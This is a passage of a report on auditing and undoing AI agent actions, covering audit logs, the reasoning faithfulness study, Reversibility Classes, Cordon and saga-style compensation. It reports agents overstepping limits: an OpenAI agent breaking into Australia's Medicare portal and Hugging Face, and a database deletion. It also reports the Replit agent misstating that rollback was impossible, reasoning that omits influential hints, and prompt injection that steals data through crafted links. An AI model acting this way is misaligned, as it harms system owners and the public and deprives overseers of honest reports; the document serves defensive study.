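To show that current agents are poorly prepared for audits, Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, a program that inspects source code without running it. It produced 617 security findings in six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are weak evidence about auditability, because a tool that accepts dangerous input may still log it perfectly, and the scan did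 not measure the quality of any logs. The count is also uncertain, because only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When the group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with a later version of the program, automated triage classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. If a similar share of the 617 findings were false positives, the count would not be the lower bound that Nian and colleagues say it is.

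The results on speed are more convincing. Aegis is a gateway that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a weak objection to audit records, at least for this design and for calls that don't need a person's approval. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged about six of 500 harmless calls. The attack result is weaker evidence, since the researchers selected the attacks. Even Aegis records the immediate executor and the session more reliably than the full chain of delegation.

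The last experiments test whether text can still be traced to individual agents when the logs are gone. In implicit execution tracing, the software slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key as the agent generates text. An investigator with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to the right agent. In a harsher test without agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, against 0% to 4% for the comparison methods. A blind guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the harsher test presumably uses a stricter measure than naming one agent.

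This is a limited substitute for a log. The company has to build in the signal before the incident, and it needs control over how the model selects words, which a customer of a commercial model may not have. The method can suggest who wrote an email, but it can't establish whether anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues say that it can neither check policies nor repair altered records.

"Auditable Agents" does not yet include a complete audit of a deployed system, and it examines no commercial systems. Its framework is therefore best used as a specification for a log. There is decent evidence that a company can meet this specification with little overhead, but only indirect evidence of how far companies fall short of it.

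### Detection delay and the Australian Medicare portal

A complete and well-protected log is of little use until someone checks it. The paper's measure for this is audit detection latency, the time from a violation to the moment when the record makes it possible to determine the violation:

*ADL = t(detect) − t(violate)*

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States) and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal's public interface for requesting reports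 had a flaw that let the agent run its own commands on the server without logging in. The agent was part of OpenAI's training and evaluation work, not a company's live process, but the delay that followed could happen to any company that stores more records than it reads.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, at least 29 days after that. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

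OpenAI found the breach by going through old records, so the evidence had apparently existed for weeks. Read strictly, the paper's metric could therefore be close to zero here, because it measures the time until the record makes a violation determinable, even if nobody has noticed it yet. The time until somebody finds the violation is what matters to a company. The company should measure the time from discovery to notification separately, because faster checks don't shorten it.

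OpenAI learned of the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents, a search it began after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had not raised the alarm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

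Kwon said the later delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he now thinks it better to inform those affected even with partial information. The email of 10 September stated that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI later said the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, a Romanian report that cites Politico. OpenAI maintained throughout that it found no access to patient records. An early notice may therefore need correction, but with one the agency could have closed the hole weeks sooner.

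Searching old logs is also expensive. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review around 50 petabytes of data, with about 7,000 dedicated processors. In The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, the company describes working back through its records "month by month". It is cheaper to evaluate structural rules as each entry arrives, and OpenAI has moved in this direction. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"* reports Kwon's statement that the company now monitors tests in real time and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a forbidden way. Such an alarm works only for rules someone has written down, so periodic searches are still needed for everything else.

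### Whether stored reasoning explains an action

Many current models produce reasoning text before a tool call. Yu wants the audit trail to preserve this reasoning, because an organization needs to know why the agent acted as well as what it did. Yu does not test whether the text reliably explains why the agent acted.

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, such as the Replit agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible. The earlier reasoning existed when the model produced the tool call and may have influenced it. But it can omit a factor that changed what the model did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned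 the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, and an agent's work differs from a quiz, so the percentages may not carry over to a current agent. They are still a good reason not to treat a factor's absence from the reasoning as proof that it played no role.

Stored reasoning can give an investigator leads. If it mentions a token in an unrelated file, she knows which file to open. She can then confirm this from the tool calls, and should base her finding on them. The model's complete input is often more informative than its reasoning. If a customer's message contained a hidden command, the stored input includes it, whether or not the model mentioned it.

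For some decisions, a company can obtain a reason that doesn't depend on the model. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents only propose changes and a central component accepts or refuses them according to fixed rules. In one example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each sees only its own part, so both purchases look affordable, but together they could exceed the budget. The central component sees the total, accepts one proposal and refuses the other. It writes exactly one entry per decision to an append-only ledger, and the entry for a refusal names the rule that the change would have broken.

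That reason is reliable because the rule determined the outcome. It explains why the system refused $60,000, but not why the agent proposed it. For accountability, explaining the refusal is usually more important, and none of the five conditions requires explaining the proposal. Nian and colleagues limit the record to actions such as tool calls, approvals and delegations, and leave out the model's internal states.

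### Full logs and sensitive data

A log that satisfies all five conditions for the email run contains the customer's record, her order history, two drafts of an email about her, and the names of the employees involved. It is a second copy of sensitive data, which may have different readers and be kept longer than the original. European data protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they collect to what they need, and Nian and colleagues concede that comprehensive records can conflict with this requirement. They propose selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but do not show which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. Sterling leaves the confidentiality of the log out of scope.

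The email shows why redaction is difficult. If the log keeps only fingerprints of the two texts, an auditor can confirm that the employee approved exactly what went out, but not whether the email disclosed something private, which was the recipient's complaint. A company could check for private data when it sends the email and log the result, but then the auditor has to trust that check. So the company probably has to keep the full text somewhere, at least for actions that may lead to a dispute.

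The company can keep only a fingerprint of the text in the log entry and put the text itself in a separate encrypted store with fewer readers and its own deletion date. When the company deletes the text, either at the customer's demand or because the legal retention period has ended, the hash chain stays valid, since it was computed from the fingerprint. The company should mix a secret random value into each fingerprint and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise someone could recover a short text, such as a phone number, by computing the fingerprints of all possible numbers until one matches.

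## Reversibility Classes, a test of which agent actions can be undone

An audit record is written after an agent acts, so it cannot help a company decide whether to allow the action. Permissions apply earlier, but they give little indication of whether the company could recover if the agent used a tool wrongly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose checking before each tool call whether it can be undone. Their system, Reversibility Classes, sorts calls into five classes by how far someone could undo them, and pauses the agent before calls that are harder to undo.

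### Five classes of tool call

The table gives the classes and the policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for each. The examples are invented.

| Class | Definition | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing in the outside systems under consideration | Act alone | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify | Correcting an address in an internal file that keeps old versions |
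| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Booking a courier that the shop can cancel for $5 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unbounded effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state belong here | Ask every time | Revoking an employee's access |
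| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | Emailing a customer's file to a stranger |

A class describes what happens if the call succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover malfunctions. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class. An unrecognized call counts as R4.

An action's class depends on the arguments as well as the tool. A file editor may offer a preview that changes nothing, and a rule can lower preview calls to R0. Such rules have to describe the safe form precisely. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes, so a rule should not rely on the first word alone.

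The refund for the broken lamp is hard to classify, but R3 seems a better fit than R2. If the agent issued it by mistake, the shop would have to ask the customer to return the $80, and she might refuse.

The software makes fewer distinctions than the table. By default, it asks a person for approval before any R2, R3 or R4 call and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the company's existing permissions. A company can configure it to refuse calls in the highest classes.

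### Three conditions for exact restoration

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the call. The actor must already be authorized to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change.

The PocketOS incident shows why the authority to restore is a separate condition. A recent copy of the deleted database existed, but only Railway's engineers could restore it, so for Crane the deletion was R3 at best.

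The condition about outsiders is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an agent cuts the price of a lamp from $80 to $8 overnight, and the shop can restore the old price. If forty people have ordered at $8 by morning, restoring the price doesn't cancel their orders. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call a similar case phantom compensation: a company withdraws an offer, but a supplier has already acted on it. The company can't reverse the supplier's decision with a tool call. It can only control whether and when outsiders see the offer.

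For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi put every intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. A company may put other calls in a lower class if it documents why, for instance because it takes a backup first, but disclosures must stay in R4. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that undo should refer to consequences as well as commands, since cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has already copied.

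Incidental notifications are a weakness of the scheme. If an agent closes a support ticket and the system automatically emails the customer, Waghmare and Sufi classify the call by the ticket, which the agent can reopen. A reviewer who also counts the email would choose a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. This matters to companies because many business systems send notifications whenever a record changes.

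### Internal state and the state of the world

Many agent products offer some form of rewind, but it often restores only the agent's own state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides the state of a run into epistemic state and world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context, beliefs and collected information, which software can always rewind by cutting the context back to an earlier point. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made elsewhere, only some of which can be reversed.

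Rewinding an agent's state does not reverse its actions in other systems and may repeat them. LangGraph, LangChain's software for building agents, lets developers return a run to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. LangChain's documentation warns that the steps after the checkpoint then run again, including requests to other systems. If one of those steps was the $80 refund, the shop may pay twice. A rewind screen should at least tell the user which effects will remain. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a dialog that previews which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

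Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those that permit compensation, and those that are irreversible. They count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would put the same email in R4 if it went to an outsider. Both classifications are reasonable, since a correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time but does nothing for a confidential attachment. *Revisable by Design* requires only that the compensation be acceptable under the user's revised request, while the test for R4 is whether anyone can take the information back.

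The main conclusion of Reversibility Classes is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If the user changes her mind halfway through a task, a better model can plan the remaining steps better, but it can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions of the four classes, but the conclusion is still useful in practice. To make an agent easier to correct, a company has to change the agent's tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or move the irreversible steps towards the end of the task.

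Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

*ρ = tools whose effects are absent or exactly reversible / all available tools*

A support agent that can look up orders, correct addresses, write internal notes, issue refunds and send emails has a ratio *ρ* of 3/5, or 0.6. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least *(1 − ρ)n* of the actions in a run of *n* steps, or 40% in this case, can be expected to carry unavoidable costs. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, and a support agent may well look up fifty orders for every email it sends.

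In the experiment, users changed a requirement after the agent had already taken an action that conflicted with it. The proposed method goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action, compensates for completed actions where necessary, and replans from there. In the main test, with the model DeepSeek-V3, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for undoing everything and starting over, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. But it discarded only 0.78 completed steps per run, against 11.41 for a restart. Because the tools were simulated, the results are evidence of saved work but provide little evidence about whether a real hotel would accept the cancellation.

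There is still little research on undoing agents' external effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count combines works that revert an agent's memory, compensate for a half-finished workflow or undo an external effect. According to the survey, the count is almost certainly too high for external effects, which are the hardest of the three to undo.

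### 536 tools and one assisted review

Waghmare and Sufi published a registry that assigns reversibility classes, with a reason for each, to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | Rounded share of the registry | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 62% | 333 |
| Restorable (R1) | 6% | 31 |
| Compensable (R2) | 3% | 18 |
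| Hard to recover (R3) | 7% | 39 |
| Irreversible (R4) | 21% | 115 |

Most tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, more than half are in class R4, and just 31 meet the conditions for exact restoration.

These figures describe available tools, and agents may rarely use the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call on its own, without seeing the customers' wider systems, and almost half the calls came from software engineering. A company could therefore have many R4 tools and still need to stop its agents only occasionally, though a support agent that answers customers all day would use R4 tools far more often than a coding agent.

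The registry's labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance, and the attempt to check them was limited. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. He gave the first nine ratings interactively, with explanations, and approved the other 139 in batches after an AI system had proposed them. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Waghmare and Sufi state that this is not independent agreement. At least one AI suggestion wrongly put a browser search tool in R0, missing an option that writes the results to a file.

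Most disagreements are in the middle of the scale. The review confirmed the registry's class for 58 of the 68 sampled tools in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in R1, R2 or R3. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the overall match of 51% exaggerates the disagreement across the registry. Weighted by the actual size of each class, the match would be about 74%.

The most worrying result is that the R1 labels have the weakest support. The review left only one of the 31 tools in that class and moved the other 30 to higher classes. R1 labels need the best evidence because the suggested policy lets an agent make R1 changes without asking. For now, a company should treat an R1 label as a claim to test on its own systems.

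### What tool annotations leave out

MCP already lets a server describe its tools with four yes-or-no annotations: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside parties. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, calls all of them hints. A server can falsely mark a tool as read-only and delete files with it, so an application should ignore hints from untrusted servers. Even when the hints are accurate, the project recommends relying on other controls, such as network restrictions, for actual guarantees.

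Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to translate each tool's hints into one of their classes. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other tool that deals with outsiders becomes R4. Among the remaining tools, destructive ones become R3 and the others R1. No combination gives R2, because none of the hints describes compensation. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the translated class matched the registry's class for 363 and differed for 118.

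If a person has to approve everything from R2 upwards, the hints and the registry lead to different approval requirements for 61 of the tools whose classes differed. The hints would have let 20 of these run without the approval that the registry required, and would have required approval for the other 41 where the registry did not. Ten tools that the registry puts in R4 carried a read-only hint. Some of these conflicts may be errors in the registry, since nobody has independently established the correct classes.

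The hints are also often missing or unused. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers at random and found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no annotations. MCP's defaults treat these tools as potentially destructive, but applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive didn't change whether a person had to approve an ordinary call, because the software either asked regardless of the marking or didn't ask at all. A company that relies on annotations should first check that its own harness reads them.

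### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi next tested whether their software would pause agents at the right moments. They took 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and tau-squared-bench simulates customer service. For each recorded call, they worked out whether a given policy would have required approval.

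The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these they could link it to a particular action.

| Policy | Attack actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

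The session guard tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, even though the purpose is to read, because the request goes to somebody else's server and the web address can contain data. An attacker can therefore steal a private message by telling the agent to open a link with the message written into it.

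In this test, the five classes stop 11 more attack actions than the simple rule about writes only because of this treatment of web requests. Without it, they stop the same number as the rule, with almost as many approval requests. A company that already requires approval for every write could probably get most of the benefit by also requiring it for web requests made after its agent has read private data.

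Averaging the nine extra requests over all 1,209 harmless runs is misleading, because the increase came entirely from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, as did the additional attack actions. In the workspace's 21 harmless runs, approval requests rose from 34 to 47, or by 38%. A slight fall in another domain offset part of this, and in the customer-service runs the guard and the write rule triggered requests equally often. A company whose agents browse the web should expect something closer to the Slack result.

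Automatic backups removed only one of the 1,904 requests in the harmless runs. Backing up a private file before an agent adds to it can lower the call's class to R1, but few of the recorded actions were private file changes of this kind.

A replay also can't show what people or agents would do after a pause, because nobody approved or refused anything in the recording and the agent carried on. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) ran a related check on live agents in simulated customer service. Before each call that changes data, POLAR searches a handwritten catalogue for a sequence of actions that would undo the change. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.8.

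Task scores improved in eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. For airline bookings, four of six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model for airline bookings, fell from 0.383 to 0.173 in retail. Kang and colleagues do not establish why, but part of the reason may be that much of an agent's useful work involves actions that are hard to undo. Blocking all of these actions is too crude, and a company needs a way to allow the right ones.

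### Undoing a mistake without losing later work

Backups cause a different problem when other people keep working on the same data. Suppose an agent mistakenly shortens the delivery time in a draft contract, and an hour later a colleague changes the payment term in another paragraph. If somebody then notices the agent's mistake and restores a backup from before it, the colleague's change is erased too. The contract terms are invented, but the outcome matches that in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment.

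| Version of the file | Delivery | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the agent's edit | 5 days | 30 days |
| After the agent's edit | 2 days | 30 days |
| After the colleague's edit | 2 days | 14 days |
| Result of restoring the snapshot | 5 days | 30 days |
| Result of conditional restoration | 2 days | 14 days |
| Result of a three-way merge | 5 days | 14 days |

Restoring the snapshot removes both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. A test that only compares the file with its original state would count this as a perfect recovery.

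Conditional restoration first checks whether the file has changed since the agent's edit. If it has, the system leaves the file as it is, which protects the colleague's work but also leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person sorts it out.

A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, so it can undo the agent's change and keep the colleague's later edit. This worked in all four variants of the test file. When both had edited the same line, the merge could not separate the changes and left the file unchanged, as conditional restoration did. Snapshot restoration erased the colleague's edit every time.

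However, a contract that merges cleanly may not make sense. The colleague may have shortened the payment term because she believed delivery would take two days. The merged text then combines her concession with a delivery time she never considered. Someone should still read the result, because a merge detects overlapping text but can't detect that one person relied on another's mistake.

Databases permit a similar approach. In tests with SQLite, a small database system, Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value before an update and later restored it only if the record still held the agent's value. This reversed the mistake and preserved changes to other records. If someone had changed the same record since, the reverse update did nothing. If an agent has overwritten an address, this is much safer than restoring the whole database from last night's backup.

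The registry puts committing in Git, or saving a new version, in R1 because a reset can remove the latest commit. The label doesn't mention that this undo works only under certain conditions. In one test, a colleague had committed after the agent, so the reset removed her commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although her file remained on disk. In another, the reset restored the files but lost the markers of an unfinished merge.

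These experiments used small artificial files and databases, and the later edits came one at a time. They didn't cover two people writing at the same moment or a crash halfway through a recovery. The recovery procedures were part of the test setup. The released software can require confirmation that a backup exists, but it doesn't make the backup or carry out the merge. A company that adopts the classes still has to build those steps itself and test them with later edits in place.

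### Harm before the undo

Waghmare and Sufi emphasize that reversibility differs from severity. An action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. Suppose an agent raises the alarm temperature of a vaccine refrigerator at 6 p.m., and a technician restores the old setting at 8 the next morning. The old value was on record, the technician was allowed to write it back, and no outsider saw the change. But if the refrigerator warmed up overnight, the vaccines are still spoiled.

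Strictly, the class should reflect such consequences, so this call doesn't belong in R1. But a registry entry for a general tool that updates settings won't show that one of the settings protects vaccines unless the company supplies that information.

The opposite mismatch is more common. A thank-you email to a customer is R4, since nobody can unsend it, and it is almost always harmless. Reading can also be risky without changing anything. When Claude scored groups of tool calls for Anthropic on a scale from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, while cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2. (Some of the trades may have been simulated.)

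A company therefore has to set separate limits on the size of the possible harm, such as the amount of money, the number of records or the time before anyone would notice. Changing the refrigerator setting should need approval even though the setting is easy to restore. An agent can send thank-you emails from a template that a person has approved in advance, which is compatible with R4 and spares reviewers a long queue of harmless requests.

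## Cordon and the saga pattern, holding effects back and compensating for them

How reversible an action is depends partly on when it takes effect. The shop can delete an email while it waits in a queue, but can't unsend it afterwards. A company can therefore let the agent finish its task and release the external effects only after a check, as Cordon, a research prototype from 2026, does. Where a process can't wait, the company can let each step take effect immediately and prepare a second action that offsets it. This is called the saga pattern and comes from database research of the 1980s.

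### A leak made of acceptable steps

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes an agent that helps a company diagnose an outage. The agent reads the application's logs, which contain an API key. It runs commands to summarize the errors, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each request looks fine on its own, since reading logs and notifying colleagues are part of the agent's job. But if the summary includes the key, the message will reveal it to everyone in the channel.

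Scoped permissions don't help here, because the agent is allowed to read the logs and to post to Slack. A filter on outgoing text may catch the key in its original form and miss it once the agent has encoded or paraphrased it. Chen and colleagues give a general reason for such failures. A control *M* sees only a part of a run's history *H*, written *π_M(H)*. If a harmful history *H* and a harmless history *H′* look the same to the control, so that

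*π_M(H) = π_M(H′)*

then the control can't reliably decide which one to allow. A check that sees only the Slack call can't tell whether the text came from a public status page or from a log with a key in it.

### How Cordon runs a task

Cordon intercepts each tool call before the harness runs it. It groups the calls that serve one task into a transaction, which it accepts or rejects as a whole.

In the prepare phase, the agent works more or less as usual, but its changes don't reach their destination. File changes go into shadow state, a private version of the workspace. If the agent opens its note again, it sees the version it wrote, while everyone else still sees the old files. The Slack message goes into an outbox with its destination, the approval it needs and an idempotency key, which lets the receiving system detect a repeated request.

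Cordon also records which data went into which result. In the example, this lineage runs from the log to the summary to the Slack message. Cordon builds it from the tools' inputs and outputs, so it doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did. The link remains even if the summary no longer contains the key verbatim.

The validate phase checks the lineage, the file changes, the waiting messages and the agent's authority together. The condition for going ahead is

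*commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)*

Cordon lets a transaction take effect only if it satisfies the current constraints (the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's policy), all its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can reverse its local writes and deletions. The outage task fails the first condition because its lineage connects a secret to a channel that is not authorized to receive secrets.

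Cordon then either commits or aborts. To commit, it copies the shadow files into the real workspace and releases the messages in the outbox. To abort, it discards the files and cancels the messages. An action that needs a person's approval waits in the outbox, and the approval covers only that action, destination and period.

Before it commits, Cordon logs every change it is about to make so that it can recover from a crash. After a restart, it compares the log with the files and either finishes the changes or rolls them back. If the crash came in the middle of a command, Cordon leaves the case for a person to resolve, because the log can't show how far the command got.

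Under the lineage rule, a harmless message such as "checkout has been failing since 14:00" may have the same lineage as the leak, because it may come from the same log as the key. Cordon would presumably stop it too, or send it to a person, unless the company had authorized the channel for such data.

### What the tests of Cordon measured

Chen and colleagues built the test workflows and ran the tests themselves. They combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once, to make 45 workflows. The tasks follow patterns from published benchmarks, and the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

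Without any control, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 workflows. Cordon stopped it in all 45, while software that imitated the existing defences stopped it in 14, detected it only afterwards in five and missed it in 26.

Cordon's advantage is probably smaller in practice. The existing defences in the test were imitations of the products companies buy, and each workflow seems to have run with only one of them, whereas a company can combine several. The test also defined violations by the same rules that Cordon enforces. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that Cordon enforces its rules across many steps, but weak evidence that it would stop harms that no rule covers.

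Tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it, excluding time spent waiting for approval. Chen and colleagues explain that Cordon cut unsafe runs short, so the model had less to do. All 45 workflows contained a risk, so this result is little evidence of how Cordon affects the speed of harmless work, where there are no unsafe runs to cut short. Cordon's own processing took up 22% to 23% of the measured time.

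Including approval waits, the average task in the tests took 31.35 seconds with Cordon when every request was approved and 23.64 seconds when every request was rejected, compared with 25.55 seconds without Cordon. The figures imply an average wait of roughly 12 seconds when every request was approved, and most managers take longer than that to answer.

Cordon did not reduce the agent's success on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks. The agent's score rose from 87.5% to 90% on one and stayed at 100% on the other. Chen and colleagues do not report how often Cordon requested approval during these tasks, which a company would need to know to estimate the burden on its staff.

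Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials of five scripted failures, and the task could resume every time. Git's ordinary restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences in the files, and no task could resume. A more thorough Git cleanup let the task resume in 12 of 15 trials, but failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon is fast because it only discards a copy it made earlier. All the trials involved files, and none tried to recall a message or a payment.

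An agent that has been rolled back may also repeat its mistake if it has no record of the first attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by restoring the agent's context and environment together while keeping information from the failed attempt.

### Effects that can't wait

Cordon protects only what passes through it. A developer must declare what each tool reads, changes and sends, and Cordon rejects unsupported tools or records that they crossed its boundary. It might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. It runs commands without network access by default, so the agent's request would not have reached Railway. But if the task had required access to Railway, the company would have put Railway on the list of allowed hosts, and the outcome would have depended on whether Cordon recognized the request as a deletion.

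Business systems are a bigger problem. Cordon can make a private copy of a folder, but not of a payment provider, so most of what a support agent does would have to go through the outbox. Some of those actions produce information the agent needs for its next step. Suppose the shop's agent has to book a courier and email the customer the tracking number. While the booking waits in the outbox, there is no tracking number, so the agent can't finish the email. The agent also has to try charging a card to find out whether the bank will accept it.

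Conversations have the same problem. Cordon treats a reply to the user as an external effect, but a customer in a live chat won't wait until the whole task has passed validation. The shop would have to divide the chat into short transactions and release each reply as it goes, so it couldn't withdraw an earlier reply if a later step revealed a problem.

Holding back works best for effects whose results no later step needs, such as notifications and final reports. Fortunately, many of these are also the hardest to undo. The company usually has to make bookings and charges right away, then compensate for them if a later step fails.

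### An order that fails at the courier

Databases had a related problem long before agents, because a transaction that runs for hours can keep records locked and make short transactions wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each small transaction releases its records when it finishes, so other work can run in between. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

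If the steps are *T₁* to *Tₙ*, each has a compensation, *C₁* to *Cₙ*. When step *Tⱼ* fails, the system runs

*T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁*

so it compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest. An order for an $80 lamp could look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation | What happens if the courier booking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Reserve the lamp | Return it to stock | Completed, then compensated second |
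| T₂ | Charge the card $80 | Refund $80 | Completed, then compensated first |
| T₃ | Book a courier | Cancel the booking | Fails |
| T₄ | Email a confirmation | None; a correction at most | Never starts |

The reverse order matters if a recovery step fails. If the refund fails, for example, the lamp is still reserved for the customer, so the shop can try another courier and deliver what she paid for. If the shop had returned the lamp to stock first, someone else might have bought it, and the customer would have neither the lamp nor her money.

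The pattern assumes that the third step either succeeded or had no effect, but with outside services the system can't always tell which. The courier may have accepted the booking and its reply may have been lost. The shop then refunds the customer and releases the lamp, but a driver still turns up to collect it. The system should therefore ask the courier whether a booking exists before compensating.

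The shop also doesn't return exactly to its starting point, so in this report's terms this is compensation rather than restoration. The customer's statement shows a charge and a refund, the payment provider may keep its fee, and the website may have listed the last lamp as sold out for a few minutes.

### Sagas for agents that choose their own steps

An ordinary saga has a fixed list of steps, so a programmer can write all the compensations in advance. An agent may check stock twice, try a different courier or skip a step, so the recovery has to match the steps it took.

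*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) extends the pattern to several agents working on one task. It records the agents' operations, the business data they change, and the dependencies between them. If the customer orders a lamp and a rug and only the lamp's courier fails, the dependencies show that the rug can still go out. Separate agents with short, limited inputs check the work at critical points, because Chang and Geng consider a model unreliable at finding its own errors. They report better consistency and recovery from disruptions than with a language model working alone.

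SagaLLM still depends heavily on models. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a plan, a person checks it, and a model turns it into code. The model also chooses the compensation for each step and the data to pass to it. If the model picks the wrong booking number, the recovery cancels somebody else's booking.

RAC moves more of this work into ordinary software. It wraps around an existing agent and logs every tool call and result. If the courier booking fails, it proceeds as follows:

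1. It tries the booking again if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks a model for an alternative, such as a tool that books a different courier.
3. If that fails too, it goes through the log backwards. It finds the charge, takes the payment number from the stored result and issues the refund, then releases the lamp.
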